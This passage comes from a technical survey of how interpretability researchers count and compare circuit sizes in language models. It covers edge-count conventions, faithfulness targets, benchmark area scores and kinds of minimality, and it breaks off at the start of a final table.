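To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked heads or links by the effect of replacing each one alone, then kept the top ones until these accounted for 90% of the logit difference. For copying a string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed nine heads, compared with 61 for the original. On IOI, greater-than and docstring tasks across the two models, the original versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads and 5.4 to 97 times as many links as the sparse ones. Ranking heads one at a time is crude, so a better search might find a circuit of far fewer than 61 heads in the original model.

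The sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer links in total and the sparse OLMo about 230 times fewer, which makes the reduction in circuit links less surprising. The circuits shrank by a smaller factor than the models did, so they take up a larger share of the remaining links.

Draye and colleagues also built attribution graphs for the sparse and original versions of GPT-2. Standard graphs show the effect of one feature on another as an edge, but not which parts of the attention mechanism carry it, so they counted those parts. Accounting for 90% of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer links on average in the sparse model. For example, in the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the output "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than 40 in the original. These figures describe only the attention behind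 each edge, so they don't show that the sparse model's graphs have fewer features.

The extra training also changed which heads matter. On IOI and greater-than, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions of the model, so the smaller circuits are not just the original ones with the unimportant parts removed.

### Removing weights after training

Setting weights to zero in a trained model doesn't necessarily make its circuits smaller. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested two common pruning methods on a vision transformer, a model that processes images. Removing 70% of the weights raised the circuits' share of the model's nodes by 0.8 percentage points with one method and 2.1 with the other. Making the stopping rule's penalty on size four times as strong had a much larger effect, shrinking the unpruned model's circuits from 20.6% to 7.5% of its nodes.

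Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, had more success by rewriting the weights. They approximated each of the 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small as a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. After they trained the nonzero values further, the model had a loss of 3.44. A weight-sparse model that they trained from scratch, with the same number of nonzero weights (26.77 million), had a loss of 3.45. The rewritten model needed 20.6 million tokens, and the one trained from scratch needed 2.88 billion.

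The two models needed similar numbers of edges for greater-than and gendered pronouns. On IOI and docstrings, removing the circuits from the model trained from scratch barely hurt performance or even improved it, so we can learn little from their sizes about how that model does these tasks. These results are only weak evidence against weight-sparse training, because about 68% of that model's weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues.

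The edge counts also follow different rules. Yan and colleagues count every nonzero weight attached to a selected unit, even if it leads out of the circuit. By that rule, the quotation mark circuit would have 41 edges instead of nine.

### Which of these sizes are comparable

The circuits behind the 16-fold ratio do the same tasks at the same fixed loss, so one can't be smaller than another just because it does the task worse. They also have the same kinds of nodes and edges and come from models with about the same overall ability, so the ratio reflects a difference between the models. The sparse and original models of Draye and colleagues are also comparable, because their overall losses nearly match and every circuit has to reach 90% of the logit difference.

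Circuits with the same task loss can differ in how faithful they are to their models. A circuit with a loss of 0.15 nearly matches a model whose loss is 0.14, but does noticeably worse than a model whose loss is 0.01.

The counts also can't be compared with those for circuits of heads and layers in ordinary models, such as the 68 edges that ACDC kept for greater-than. Each of the nine edges for closing a quotation mark is a single weight. In GPT-2 small, an edge from one head to another head's query depends on 98,304 weights, half for writing the first head's output and half for computing the query. An edge in the work of Draye and colleagues instead links two token positions within one head on one prompt.

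Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models to ever match the most capable models. To learn about ordinary models, they trained sparse models with "bridges" that translate activations to and from a dense model. In one test, they changed the sparse model's channel for quote type and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The two models seem to represent quote type in related ways, but the test doesn't measure how many nodes or edges the dense model uses for the task.

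## Converting between heads, edges, positions and features

Researchers have measured the IOI circuit in three units. It contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads (18%), 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, and 1,041 of 32,923 edges (3.2%). The largest of these shares is 16 times the smallest, although all three describe the same mechanism. Most of the difference follows arithmetically from the choice of unit, and some published sizes can be converted into other units by arithmetic.

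### Heads and token positions

Wang and colleagues assign each head to only one token position, so the 26 heads are 26 head-position pairs. If these are 1.1% of all pairs, the prompt must have 16 or 17 tokens, because the model's 144 heads give 2,304 pairs at 16 tokens and 2,448 at 17.

A longer prompt lowers the circuit's share of head-position pairs without changing the circuit. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, so the circuit's 26 pairs are 1.3% of the total. In a 30-token sentence, they would be 0.6%.

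### Deriving the number of edges in GPT-2 small

The total follows from the number of earlier components that each head and MLP can read. Heads in the first layer can read only the embedding. Each layer adds 13 components (12 heads and an MLP), so a head in layer ℓ, counting from zero, can read from 1 + 13ℓ components. The MLP in that layer can read from the same components and from the 12 heads in its own layer.

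| Layer | Components a head can read | Edges into heads, one input each | Edges into heads, query/key/value split | Edges into the MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 | 36 | 13 |
| 1 | 14 | 168 | 504 | 26 |
| 2 | 27 | 324 | 972 | 39 |
| 11 | 144 | 1,728 | 5,184 | 156 |
| All 12 layers | | 10,440 | 31,320 | 1,014 |

The logits can read all 157 writers, which adds 157 edges. The total is 10,440 + 1,014 + 157 = 11,611 edges with one input per head, and 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491 with the split.

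For a model with L layers of H heads, the general formula is

edges = n·[L + (H+1)·L(L−1)/2] + (H+1)·L(L+1)/2 + (H+1)·L + 1,

where n is the number of separate attention inputs per layer. It is 3H with the split, H with one input per head, and 1 if all the heads in a layer share an input. In GPT-2 small, n = 1 gives the 2,041 edges in Senthil Kumar's graph. The formula also reproduces the 43,993 edges in the same paper's graph of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 32 heads.

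The graph of Conmy and colleagues has 432 more edges, probably three internal links for each head. The published totals for two smaller models without MLP layers support this. The docstring model's total of 1,377 is the sum of 1,281 edges between components and 96 internal links. The total of 305 for a two-layer model with eight heads per layer is the sum of 257 edges between components and 48 internal links.

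### Which totals papers use

Several papers use a count of 32,491 edges, including the one by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov that introduced EAP-IG. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) lists 158 nodes for this graph. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) lists 156 nodes and the same 32,491 edges. The 156 nodes exclude the embedding and the logits, but the edge count must include their connections, since 156 nodes would have only 31,890 edges without them.

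*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) considers only connections between heads. The 12 layers form 66 pairs, each with 144 pairs of heads and three inputs per pair of heads, which makes 28,512 possible edges. Statistical tests select 1,051 of them, which describe communication between heads across the whole model. The IOI circuit has a similar total of 1,041 edges, but only 124 of those are between heads.

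Haklay and colleagues count every component separately at each token position. For IOI sentences that name the indirect object first, their graph of GPT-2 small has about 593,000 edges on average, and their graph of Llama-3-8B has about 25.7 million. With 16 or 17 tokens, 32,491 edges per position would account for 520,000 to 552,000 of the 593,000, and links between positions presumably make up the rest.

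| What the graph of GPT-2 small includes | Edges | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All components, one input per attention layer | 2,041 | Senthil Kumar |
| Heads only, query/key/value split | 28,512 | *The Communication Map of a Transformer* |
| All components, query/key/value split | 32,491 | *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits*; Elimadi |
| The same, with each head's internal links | 32,923 | Conmy and colleagues |
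| Query/key/value split at every token position | About 593,000 on IOI | Haklay and colleagues |

The last two totals that include all components but not positions differ by 1.3%, so the IOI circuit is 3.2% of either. Confusing either total with 2,041 causes a much larger error. Senthil Kumar's EAP-IG circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small has 240 edges, which is 12% of the 2,041-edge graph it came from but would be 0.7% of 32,491.

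### Merging the inputs of a head

A circuit's edge count also changes with the convention, so dividing 1,041 by 2,041 would be meaningless. The IOI circuit, for example, has 124 edges between heads. If each head has one input, an edge to a head's key and an edge to its value become a single edge, which leaves 88. If all the heads in a layer share an input, the edges from an S-inhibition head to the 13 name movers of all kinds become three edges, one for each layer that contains name movers. Merging all the edges this way leaves 30.

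| Attention inputs | IOI edges between heads | Possible edges between heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three per head | 124 | 28,512 | 0.4% |
| One per head | 88 | 9,504 | 0.9% |
| One per layer | 30 | 792 | 3.8% |

The version with 30 edges includes more of the model, because each edge feeds all 12 heads in a layer. Those 30 edges correspond to 1,080 edges in the graph with three inputs per head.

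The circuit has 3.2% of all edges, but the share is 0.4% for edges between heads and about 21% for all other edges, most of which involve an MLP layer. The total therefore depends more on how Conmy and colleagues connected the MLP layers than on the connections that Wang and colleagues traced.

### Turning a list of heads into edges

A list of heads doesn't determine a number of edges, so researchers need a rule to convert one to the other. Conmy and colleagues counted either the described connections or every edge between two selected nodes. *MIB* counts a node as all the edges that leave it.

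The table applies these rules to the IOI circuit. The last two rows are calculations for the 26 heads plus the 12 MLP layers, the embedding and the logits, which Wang and colleagues left active in their tests.

| Edges counted | Number | Share of the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The described connections | 1,041 | 3.2% |
| Every edge between two parts of the circuit | 1,770 | 5.4% |
| Every edge that leaves a part of the circuit | 6,540 | 20% |

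The 20% figure best describes what Wang and colleagues tested. They removed whole heads, so any head they kept could still send its output to every later component. The 26 heads alone have 3,641 outgoing edges, or 11% of the graph.

Under the *MIB* rule, a head in the first layer counts as 409 edges and a head in the last layer as two. A circuit with a few early heads can therefore appear larger than one with many late heads.

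### The total for CodeLlama-13B

CodeLlama-13B has 40 layers of 40 heads. With the query/key/value split, the formula gives:

- 120 × 32,020 = 3,842,400 edges into heads
- 33,620 edges into MLP layers
- 1,641 edges into the logits

The total is 3,877,661 edges. Bhaskar and colleagues published 3,872,820, which is 4,841 fewer. The embedding has 4,841 outgoing edges: 4,800 to the heads' inputs, 40 to the MLP layers and one to the logits. The published total therefore very likely excludes these edges, although the paper's formula includes masks for them, as it does for all other edges.

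The missing edges are only 0.12% of the graph, but if pruning also left them in place without counting them, the circuit with 1,041 edges would depend on up to 4,841 more edges.

### Two circuits with 1,041 edges

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 1,041 edges, and so does the circuit for Boolean expressions found in CodeLlama-13B with an instruction prompt. The match is a coincidence, since the two numbers come from unrelated methods.

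The IOI circuit contains 3.2% of the edges in GPT-2 small's graph, and the CodeLlama circuit contains 0.03% of the edges in CodeLlama's. The CodeLlama share is about 118 times smaller only because CodeLlama's graph has about 118 times as many edges. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. CodeLlama has 1,640 heads and MLP layers, 10.5 times GPT-2 small's 156, and 10.5² is about 110. A mechanism that needed the same number of edges in both models would therefore look far more concentrated in CodeLlama.

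The equal raw counts are misleading in the other direction, because each component of CodeLlama can do much more. An edge from one head to another head's query depends on 98,304 weights in GPT-2 small and about 1.3 million in CodeLlama. An MLP layer is one node in both graphs, but it has 4.7 million weights in GPT-2 small and 212 million in CodeLlama. We can't determine which of the two mechanisms is simpler from either the percentages or the counts.

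A circuit can contain a smaller share of its model's edges than a circuit in another model, yet have more edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports circuits as shares of the edges in Pythia models of several sizes. The counts below are estimates that assume the query/key/value split.

| Model | Layers and heads per layer | Published share | Estimated edges in the graph | Estimated edges in the circuit |
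|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 and 8 | 30.9% | 3,600 | 1,100 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 and 16 | 4.4% | 232,000 | 10,200 |
| Pythia-1b | 16 and 8 | 9.1% | 28,000 | 2,500 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 and 16 | 2.8% | 232,000 | 6,500 |

The share falls by a factor of 11 from the smallest model to the largest, while the estimated count rises about sixfold. Pythia-1b has twice the share of Pythia-410m but a quarter of the edges. Using one input per head would lower all four counts without changing their order.

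Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have the same number of layers and heads, so comparing their shares avoids this problem. Pythia-1.4b's circuits have about a third fewer edges than Pythia-410m's, although each edge carries a longer vector.

### Neurons

The total number of neurons also depends on which values are counted as neurons. *CircuitKIT* can score either an MLP layer's outputs or the values inside the layer, which are typically four times as numerous. In GPT-2 small, the 12 MLP layers have 9,216 outputs and 36,864 inner values. Ten neurons would be 0.11% of the outputs or 0.03% of the inner values.

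*MIB* converts neurons into edges by dividing the number of a component's outgoing edges by the width of the residual stream, which is 768 in GPT-2 small. Head 9.9 has 76 outgoing edges, so one of its 768 output values counts as about a tenth of an edge. This puts node and neuron methods on one scale, but it treats all 768 values as equally important.

Counting connections between neurons gives very different numbers. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), a neuron-level graph can have more than a billion edges even in a relatively small language model. A thousand edges would be less than 0.0001% of such a graph.

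### Choosing a total for features

The share of features in a circuit can change by a factor of thousands depending on whether the total is the whole dictionary or only the features active on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 300,000 to 10 million features for their 18-layer model and 300,000 to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest Haiku dictionary averages 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt would have about 4,700 active feature nodes, and keeping a tenth of them would leave about 470.

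| Total | 470 as a share of it |
|---|---|
| 4,700 active feature nodes on the prompt | 10% |
| 300,000 features in the smallest dictionary | 0.16% |
| 30 million features in the largest dictionary | 0.0016% |

For a single prompt, it is better to divide the graph's size by the number of active nodes than by the size of the feature dictionary. Most features in the dictionary are unrelated to the prompt, and a larger dictionary makes the share smaller even if the graph stays the same. The graph can also count the same feature at several positions, while the dictionary lists it only once.

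For a task with many prompts, the number of active features depends on which prompts and positions the researcher includes. Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders with 12,288 features on one layer of two versions of GPT-2 small. Both versions had extra training on ordinary text, and one also had adversarial training, in which small changes to the token embeddings are chosen to make the model's predictions worse. For IOI, Elimadi counted the features active at the three names and the last word, then found how many of them account for 90% of the total estimated effect on the logit difference.

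| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Features that account for 90% of the effect | 343 | 276 |
| Share of the dictionary | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Share of the active features | 21.3% | 23.1% |

The adversarially trained model needs fewer features than the other model (276 versus 343), but they make up a larger share of its active features. Elimadi prefers the count to the share because a researcher has to inspect each of those features, however many are active in total.

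An average of 32 features are active per token, so the four positions in one prompt would have at most about 128. The total of 1,612 is much higher because different prompts activate different features. Using the single-prompt total as the denominator for the whole task would give a share above 100%.

### Which conversions work

Some conversions are exact:

- A count converts into a share, or a share into a count, if the paper states the model's dimensions and which edges the graph includes.
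- A published list of edges gives the number of heads. It also gives the number of edges in a coarser graph, by merging edges as in the IOI example.
- A list of heads gives the number of edges that leave those heads or run between them.

Other conversions require the original model and prompts. A list of heads doesn't show which of their possible edges are in the circuit, and an edge to a head could matter for its query, key, value or any combination of these. Only new ablations could show the positions at which each edge matters. If each of the 1,041 IOI edges mattered at only one position, they would make up about 0.2% of the graph of Haklay and colleagues. Finding the important neurons in an MLP layer also requires new measurements.

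No formula converts between heads and features. One head can carry many features, and several heads can contribute to one feature. Even a complete attribution graph doesn't show how many heads were involved. Researchers can study the same behaviour in both units, but they have to find and test each circuit separately.

Gao and colleagues count single weights in their sparse models as edges. These weights have no counterparts in GPT-2 small because the sparse models learned different weights.

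## How the faithfulness target changes the count

Two researchers who count the same units in the same model can report different circuit sizes for one task if they require the circuit to reproduce different amounts of the behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes the usual rule as choosing the smallest set of top-ranked edges with a faithfulness of at least 80%. Hanna and colleagues used 85%, and Khadka used 90%. Each target gives one point on a curve of faithfulness against size, and a reader who sees only that point can't tell whether a slightly stricter target would add a few edges or thousands.

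### Faithfulness as a function of size

Let F(k) be the faithfulness of a circuit made of the k best edges, with interchange ablation applied to all other edges. F is 0 with no edges and 1 with all of them. The circuit's size at a given faithfulness target is the smallest k for which F(k) reaches that target.

The "best" edges are the ones that a method such as EAP-IG ranks highest, so a different method would give a different curve for the same model and task.

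### The IOI task at five targets

Elimadi published enough points to draw this curve for two versions of GPT-2 small that were trained further on the same billion tokens, one ordinarily and one adversarially. Both still score the right name above the other name on more than 99% of IOI prompts. Elimadi ranked the 32,491 edges with EAP-IG on 200 prompts, using changed versions in which the two names swap places.

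| Faithfulness target | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, ordinary training | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Edges, adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In the ordinary model, the circuit at 95% contains about half of the graph and is 31 times as large as the circuit at 70%. The target also determines which model has the smaller circuit. The ordinary model has the smaller circuit at 70%, the two tie at 80% and 85%, and the adversarially trained model has the smaller one at 90% and 95%. A comparison at 85% alone would show that adversarial training makes no difference to circuit size. Elimadi doesn't regard subgraphs below 85% as circuits, but nothing in the curve changes at that point.

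The values of F(k) show where the large numbers come from.

| Edges | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The ordinary model's curve is almost flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges. Going by these rounded values, a target of 89% gives a circuit of 2,000 edges, 90% gives 4,000, 91% gives 8,000 and 92% gives 16,000, so each one-point increase in the target doubles the circuit's size.

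Adding edges can also lower faithfulness, because some edges push the output away from the right answer. The adversarially trained model scores 0.97 with 2,000 edges but 0.92 with 4,000. Elimadi reports the first size that reaches the target, so the circuit of 2,000 edges meets a 95% target even though the circuit of 4,000 would not.

The target also affects comparisons between tasks. For greater-than, the ordinary model needs 128 edges to reach 85%, 256 to reach 90% and 8,000 to reach 95%. This makes the greater-than circuit about an eighth the size of the IOI circuit at 85%, a sixteenth at 90% and half at 95%.

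### How precise these sizes are

Elimadi tested only 16 sizes, each about twice the one before. A reported size of 16,000 edges means the curve crossed the target between 8,000 and 16,000 edges, and a reported size of 2,000 means it crossed between 1,000 and 2,000. The ordinary model's circuit at 95% could therefore be four to 16 times as large as the other model's, although the reported sizes differ by a factor of eight.

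The coarse grid also explains the four equal entries for the adversarially trained model. Its faithfulness rises from 0.61 to 0.91 between 512 and 1,000 edges, so it passes four of the five targets within one step. A finer grid would probably give four different sizes and might break the ties with the ordinary model.

Adversarial training seems to produce smaller circuits fairly consistently at high targets. Elimadi trained five more adversarial versions, using weaker attacks or giving them less weight, and each needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges at 90% and 2,000 at 95%. In another pair of models, trained on a different collection of web text, the ordinary model needed 4,000 edges at 90% and 8,000 at 95%, while the adversarially trained model needed 1,000 and 2,000. The ordinary model's advantage at 70% is less reliable, since in the second pair the adversarially trained model had the smaller circuit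 at that target too, with 512 edges compared with 1,000.

These results come from one author and one base model. Elimadi ran each circuit search once, on one fixed set of prompts, and didn't measure how much the sizes vary between repeated training runs. The ordinary model's curve is so flat that a small change in F(k) could move the reported size by a step or more.

The IOI curve also starts unexpectedly low. With one edge restored, F should usually be close to 0, but it is −0.97 in the ordinary model and −0.98 in the other. Elimadi suggests that the ranking includes harmful edges at small sizes because it ignores the sign of each edge's score. Another possibility is that the calculation treated a logit difference of 0 as the baseline. Swapping the names should roughly reverse the logit difference, so F would then start near −1, and a reported 90% would be about 95% on the usual scale. The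 models' order at each reported target would stay the same, but the percentages would not be comparable with those in other papers.

### Features show the same pattern

The ordinary model has 1,612 active features. The number counted as important rises quickly as those features must account for a larger share of the total estimated effect.

| Share of the total effect | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
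| Features, ordinary training | 48 | 193 | 343 |
| Features, adversarial training | 43 | 163 | 276 |

In the ordinary model, 48 features account for half of the effect, while the last 10% is spread over 1,269 features. Attribution graphs pruned to keep a given share of influence also grow quickly as that share rises.

Like influence, a share of the total effect doesn't measure faithfulness, so we don't know how much of the behaviour the 343 features would reproduce. The adversarially trained model needs fewer features than the other model at every level, but its edge circuit is smaller only at the two highest targets.

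### From the most likely token to all the probabilities

The logit difference for IOI compares only two names, so a circuit can match it exactly and still give the wrong probabilities for thousands of other tokens. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) measures how large a subgraph has to be to reproduce the full set of probabilities. It uses ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 5,000 passages that average 40 words and don't test any particular task.

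Their method, called s-Trace, builds a separate subgraph for each passage:

1. Run the model once. Score each edge by the size of the vector it carries, as a share of the sizes of all vectors that enter the same node.
2. Start from the last token in the last layer and add the highest-scoring edge that leads into it.
3. Keep adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into any node already in the subgraph, until it has s edges.
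4. Run the model again with every other edge set to zero, and compare the probabilities.

The comparison uses the total variation distance,

TV = ½ · Σ |P(v) − Pₛ(v)|, summed over all tokens v,

where P is the model's probability and Pₛ is the subgraph's. Suppose the model gives three words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the subgraph gives them 80%, 15% and 5%. The distance is half of 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05, which is 0.20. The subgraph has the right word in first place, but a fifth of the probability is on the wrong words.

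About 0.1% of the edges recovered the most likely token. About 1% recovered the tokens that make up the top 40–60% of the probability, and recovering more than that took roughly ten times as many edges. Beyond the top 10% of the probability, each additional share recovered multiplied the subgraph's size by about the same factor. A researcher who tries to recover only the most likely token will therefore report a much smaller subgraph than one who tries to recover all the probabilities, even for the same passage and model.

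Kervadec and colleagues count a separate edge for each head and each pair of positions it connects, plus the connections that carry each token's running sum forward. A 100-token text and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads give about 5 million edges, so 0.1% is about 5,000 edges and 1% is about 50,000. Subgraphs tended to be larger for passages where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain or its top prediction was a rare token, although both correlations were moderate.

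The researchers suggest 0.1% of the edges as a rule of thumb for the smallest circuit that can be faithful at a basic level. The CodeLlama circuit, with 0.03% of the edges, would fall below this, but the rule doesn't really apply to it because Bhaskar and colleagues used interchange ablation, which leaves in place whatever the original and changed prompts have in common. s-Trace sets removed edges to zero, so the subgraph has to supply all of that itself.

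Setting edges to zero can also put a model into states it never reaches in normal use. A large vector doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the output, so the ranking may include edges that contribute little. Kervadec and colleagues therefore treat their reported sizes as upper limits, which a better search could lower.

### Comparing methods by the area under the curve

Researchers who want to compare methods for finding circuits can avoid choosing a target by using the whole curve. The benchmark *MIB* has two scores for this, because people mean two things by a circuit. Some mean the part of the model that makes it do the task well, and others mean the smallest part that reproduces what the model does, including its mistakes. To find the part that does the task well, researchers can use CPR (the integrated circuit performance ratio), which is the area under the curve:

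CPR = ∫ F(k) dk,

where k is now the share of the model's edges and runs from 0 to 1. Higher is better. To find the part that reproduces the model, they can use CMD (the integrated circuit-model distance), the area between the curve and 1, for which 0 is best. The two scores differ most for circuits that outperform the model. A faithfulness of 1.5 raises CPR but makes CMD worse.

The benchmark approximates these areas from nine circuit sizes between 0.1% and 50% of the edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition that used both scores. The highest CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small was 2.43, so the winning circuits, averaged over sizes, recovered more than twice the model's own preference for the right name. These circuits describe the model poorly, though they may perform the task well.

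Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), one of the competing teams, point out in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that the benchmark's code also ranks edges differently for each score. For CPR it puts the most helpful edges first, while for CMD it puts the most influential edges first, whether they help or hurt. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1 8B.

| Task | Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
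| IOI | EAP | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| IOI | EAP-IG | 2.08 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | EAP | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | EAP-IG | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | EAP | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Multiple choice | Nikankin and colleagues | 1.22 | 0.45 |

For EAP on arithmetic, the CPR and CMD scores must come from different sets of circuits, because CMD is 0.01 while the gap between CPR and 1 is 0.45. If both scores described the same circuits, CMD could not be smaller than that gap. The two scores can also rank methods differently. On multiple choice, the method of Nikankin and colleagues scores better than EAP on CPR but much worse on CMD.

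An area gives no edge count and little information about small circuits. Half of the horizontal axis covers circuits with more than 50% of the edges, and only 1% of it covers circuits with less than 1%. Suppose one method finds a fully faithful circuit with 0.1% of the edges, while another needs 1%. If their faithfulness stays between 0 and 1, their CMD scores will differ by less than 0.01, so the tenfold difference in size might not show up in a table with two decimal places.

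A logarithmic axis gives small circuits more weight, so circuits that don't work can decide the result. Elimadi calculated the area under F(k) on such an axis and got 0.87 for the ordinary model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one, which favours the ordinary model. Circuits of 64 edges or fewer take up about 40% of that axis, and both models score below zero at the tested sizes in this range. Applying the CMD formula to the same published points changes only the scale of the axis, but it gives about 0.056 for the ordinary model and 0.036 for the other, which favours the adversarially trained model.

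### Comparing circuits at a fixed share of edges

A simpler method is to compare the faithfulness of circuits that have the same share of edges, often 5%. This avoids averaging over sizes that no one would use, but it can hide a large difference in how many edges are needed to reach a given faithfulness. In Elimadi's graph, 5% is about 1,600 edges. At the nearest tested sizes, 1,000 and 2,000 edges, the two models' faithfulness differs by only four to eight percentage points, although the ordinary model needs several times as many edges to reach 95%.

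A fixed share of edges can also be more than a task needs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each made of the top 5% of edges, or about 80,000 edges with the query/key/value split. One came from addition prompts, one from prompts about which object is in which box, and one from an equal mixture of the two.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
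|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is as faithful on addition as the circuit found on addition alone, and more faithful on boxes than the circuit found on boxes alone. Only 43% of its edges are also in the addition circuit, and another 55% are in the boxes circuit but not the addition circuit. Since all three circuits are the same size, the mixed one lacks more than half of the addition circuit's edges. A limit of 5% evidently allowed more edges than addition needed. The faithfulness of 0.92 doesn't show this, or that the mixed circuit contains parts of two different mechanisms.

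## Whether a reported circuit is the smallest or the only one

A researcher who reports a circuit of a certain size could be making any of three claims:

- Every part is necessary, so removing any one of them breaks the circuit.
- No smaller set of parts would do.
- No other set of the same size would do.

A circuit whose components are all necessary is not necessarily the smallest circuit. Suppose a model can produce an answer along either of two parallel paths. The first path consists of head A alone, and in the second, head B passes information to head C. The circuit made of B and C fails if either head is removed, but A alone is a smaller circuit that does the same job. A smallest circuit is also not necessarily the only one. If another head, D, did the same thing as A, then A and D would each be a smallest circuit.

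Researchers test whether a reported circuit is the smallest more often than whether it is the only one. For example, Wang and colleagues' minimality test for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit checks each of the 26 heads but doesn't search for smaller circuits.

### Kinds of minimality

Trying every smaller set of parts is rarely practical, even when the parts are whole heads. To show that no smaller circuit is as faithful as the 13-head IOI circuit, a researcher would have to rule out about 10¹⁷ sets of 12 or fewer heads. At a million sets per second, this would take more than 3,000 years.

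Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality, some harder to establish than others. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with examples from the model with heads A, B and C. In all four, the circuit must also be faithful.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is necessary | A and B (B is useless without C) |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks the circuit | B and C |
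| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks the circuit | B and C |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | A |

They also compare three ways of removing parts. Each check asks whether the circuit is still faithful.

| Method | Checks for 1,000 parts | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About 10 | The circuit is quasi-minimal |
| One pass through all parts | 1,000 | The search passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
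| Repeated passes until nothing more can go | Up to about 500,000 | The circuit is locally minimal |

The binary search puts the parts in a fixed order and removes the first half. If the circuit still works, it tries removing more; if the circuit breaks, it tries removing fewer. It stops at a point where removing one more part breaks the circuit. The single pass tests each part once, much as ACDC does. A part that was necessary when tested may become unnecessary after later removals, so the exhaustive version repeats the pass over the remaining parts until one removes nothing.

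The single pass always finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't meet this condition, since adding edges sometimes lowered them in Elimadi's IOI results.

Hadad and colleagues get the property with a stricter test. The circuit must stay close to the model for every input in a small region around each example, and for every value that the removed parts could take on inputs from a region at least as large. Their proof assumes that values from different inputs could also occur together on a single input, which is demanding because a network's later values depend on its earlier ones.

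Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. In the example, testing A first removes it and leaves B and C, while testing B first leaves only A. To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for small groups of parts whose removal breaks the model, which here are A with B and A with C. A faithful circuit must contain at least one part from every such group, and the smallest set that does so is A.

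Finding this set is the minimum hitting set problem. No known method solves it quickly in every case, but existing software can handle many practical cases. If the researchers have found only some of the groups, the solution still gives a lower limit on the circuit's size.

### Circuits with guarantees in small image models

Hadad and colleagues ran their methods on small vision networks, not transformers. The table shows average sizes from the single pass over 100 sets of images. One version checked faithfulness on sampled inputs, and the other proved it for every input in the region.

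| Images | Unit | Size, sampled inputs | Size, proven | Sampled circuits that hold for the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | Filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | Filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

The guarantee made the circuits 2–26% larger and raised the average time per circuit from less than a second to between 3 and 50 minutes.

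In a separate comparison, the binary search was fastest but produced the largest circuits, and the hitting set method was slowest. Some circuits from the single pass matched the lower limit on size, which proves that they were the smallest possible. The experiments did not include the exhaustive version. The software that provides the proofs can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, so circuits in large language models don't have such guarantees.

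### Other circuits of the same size

The third claim is easier to disprove than the second because one counterexample is enough, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* provides many. The researchers ran four discovery methods 30 times each and made every circuit the same size as a version of the circuit found by hand. The fourth method, Edge-SP, learns which edges to keep, as Edge Pruning does.

They then used interchange ablation to measure how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 new prompts. For greater-than, they measured how often the circuit chose a later year.

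| Task | Size | Hand-found | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
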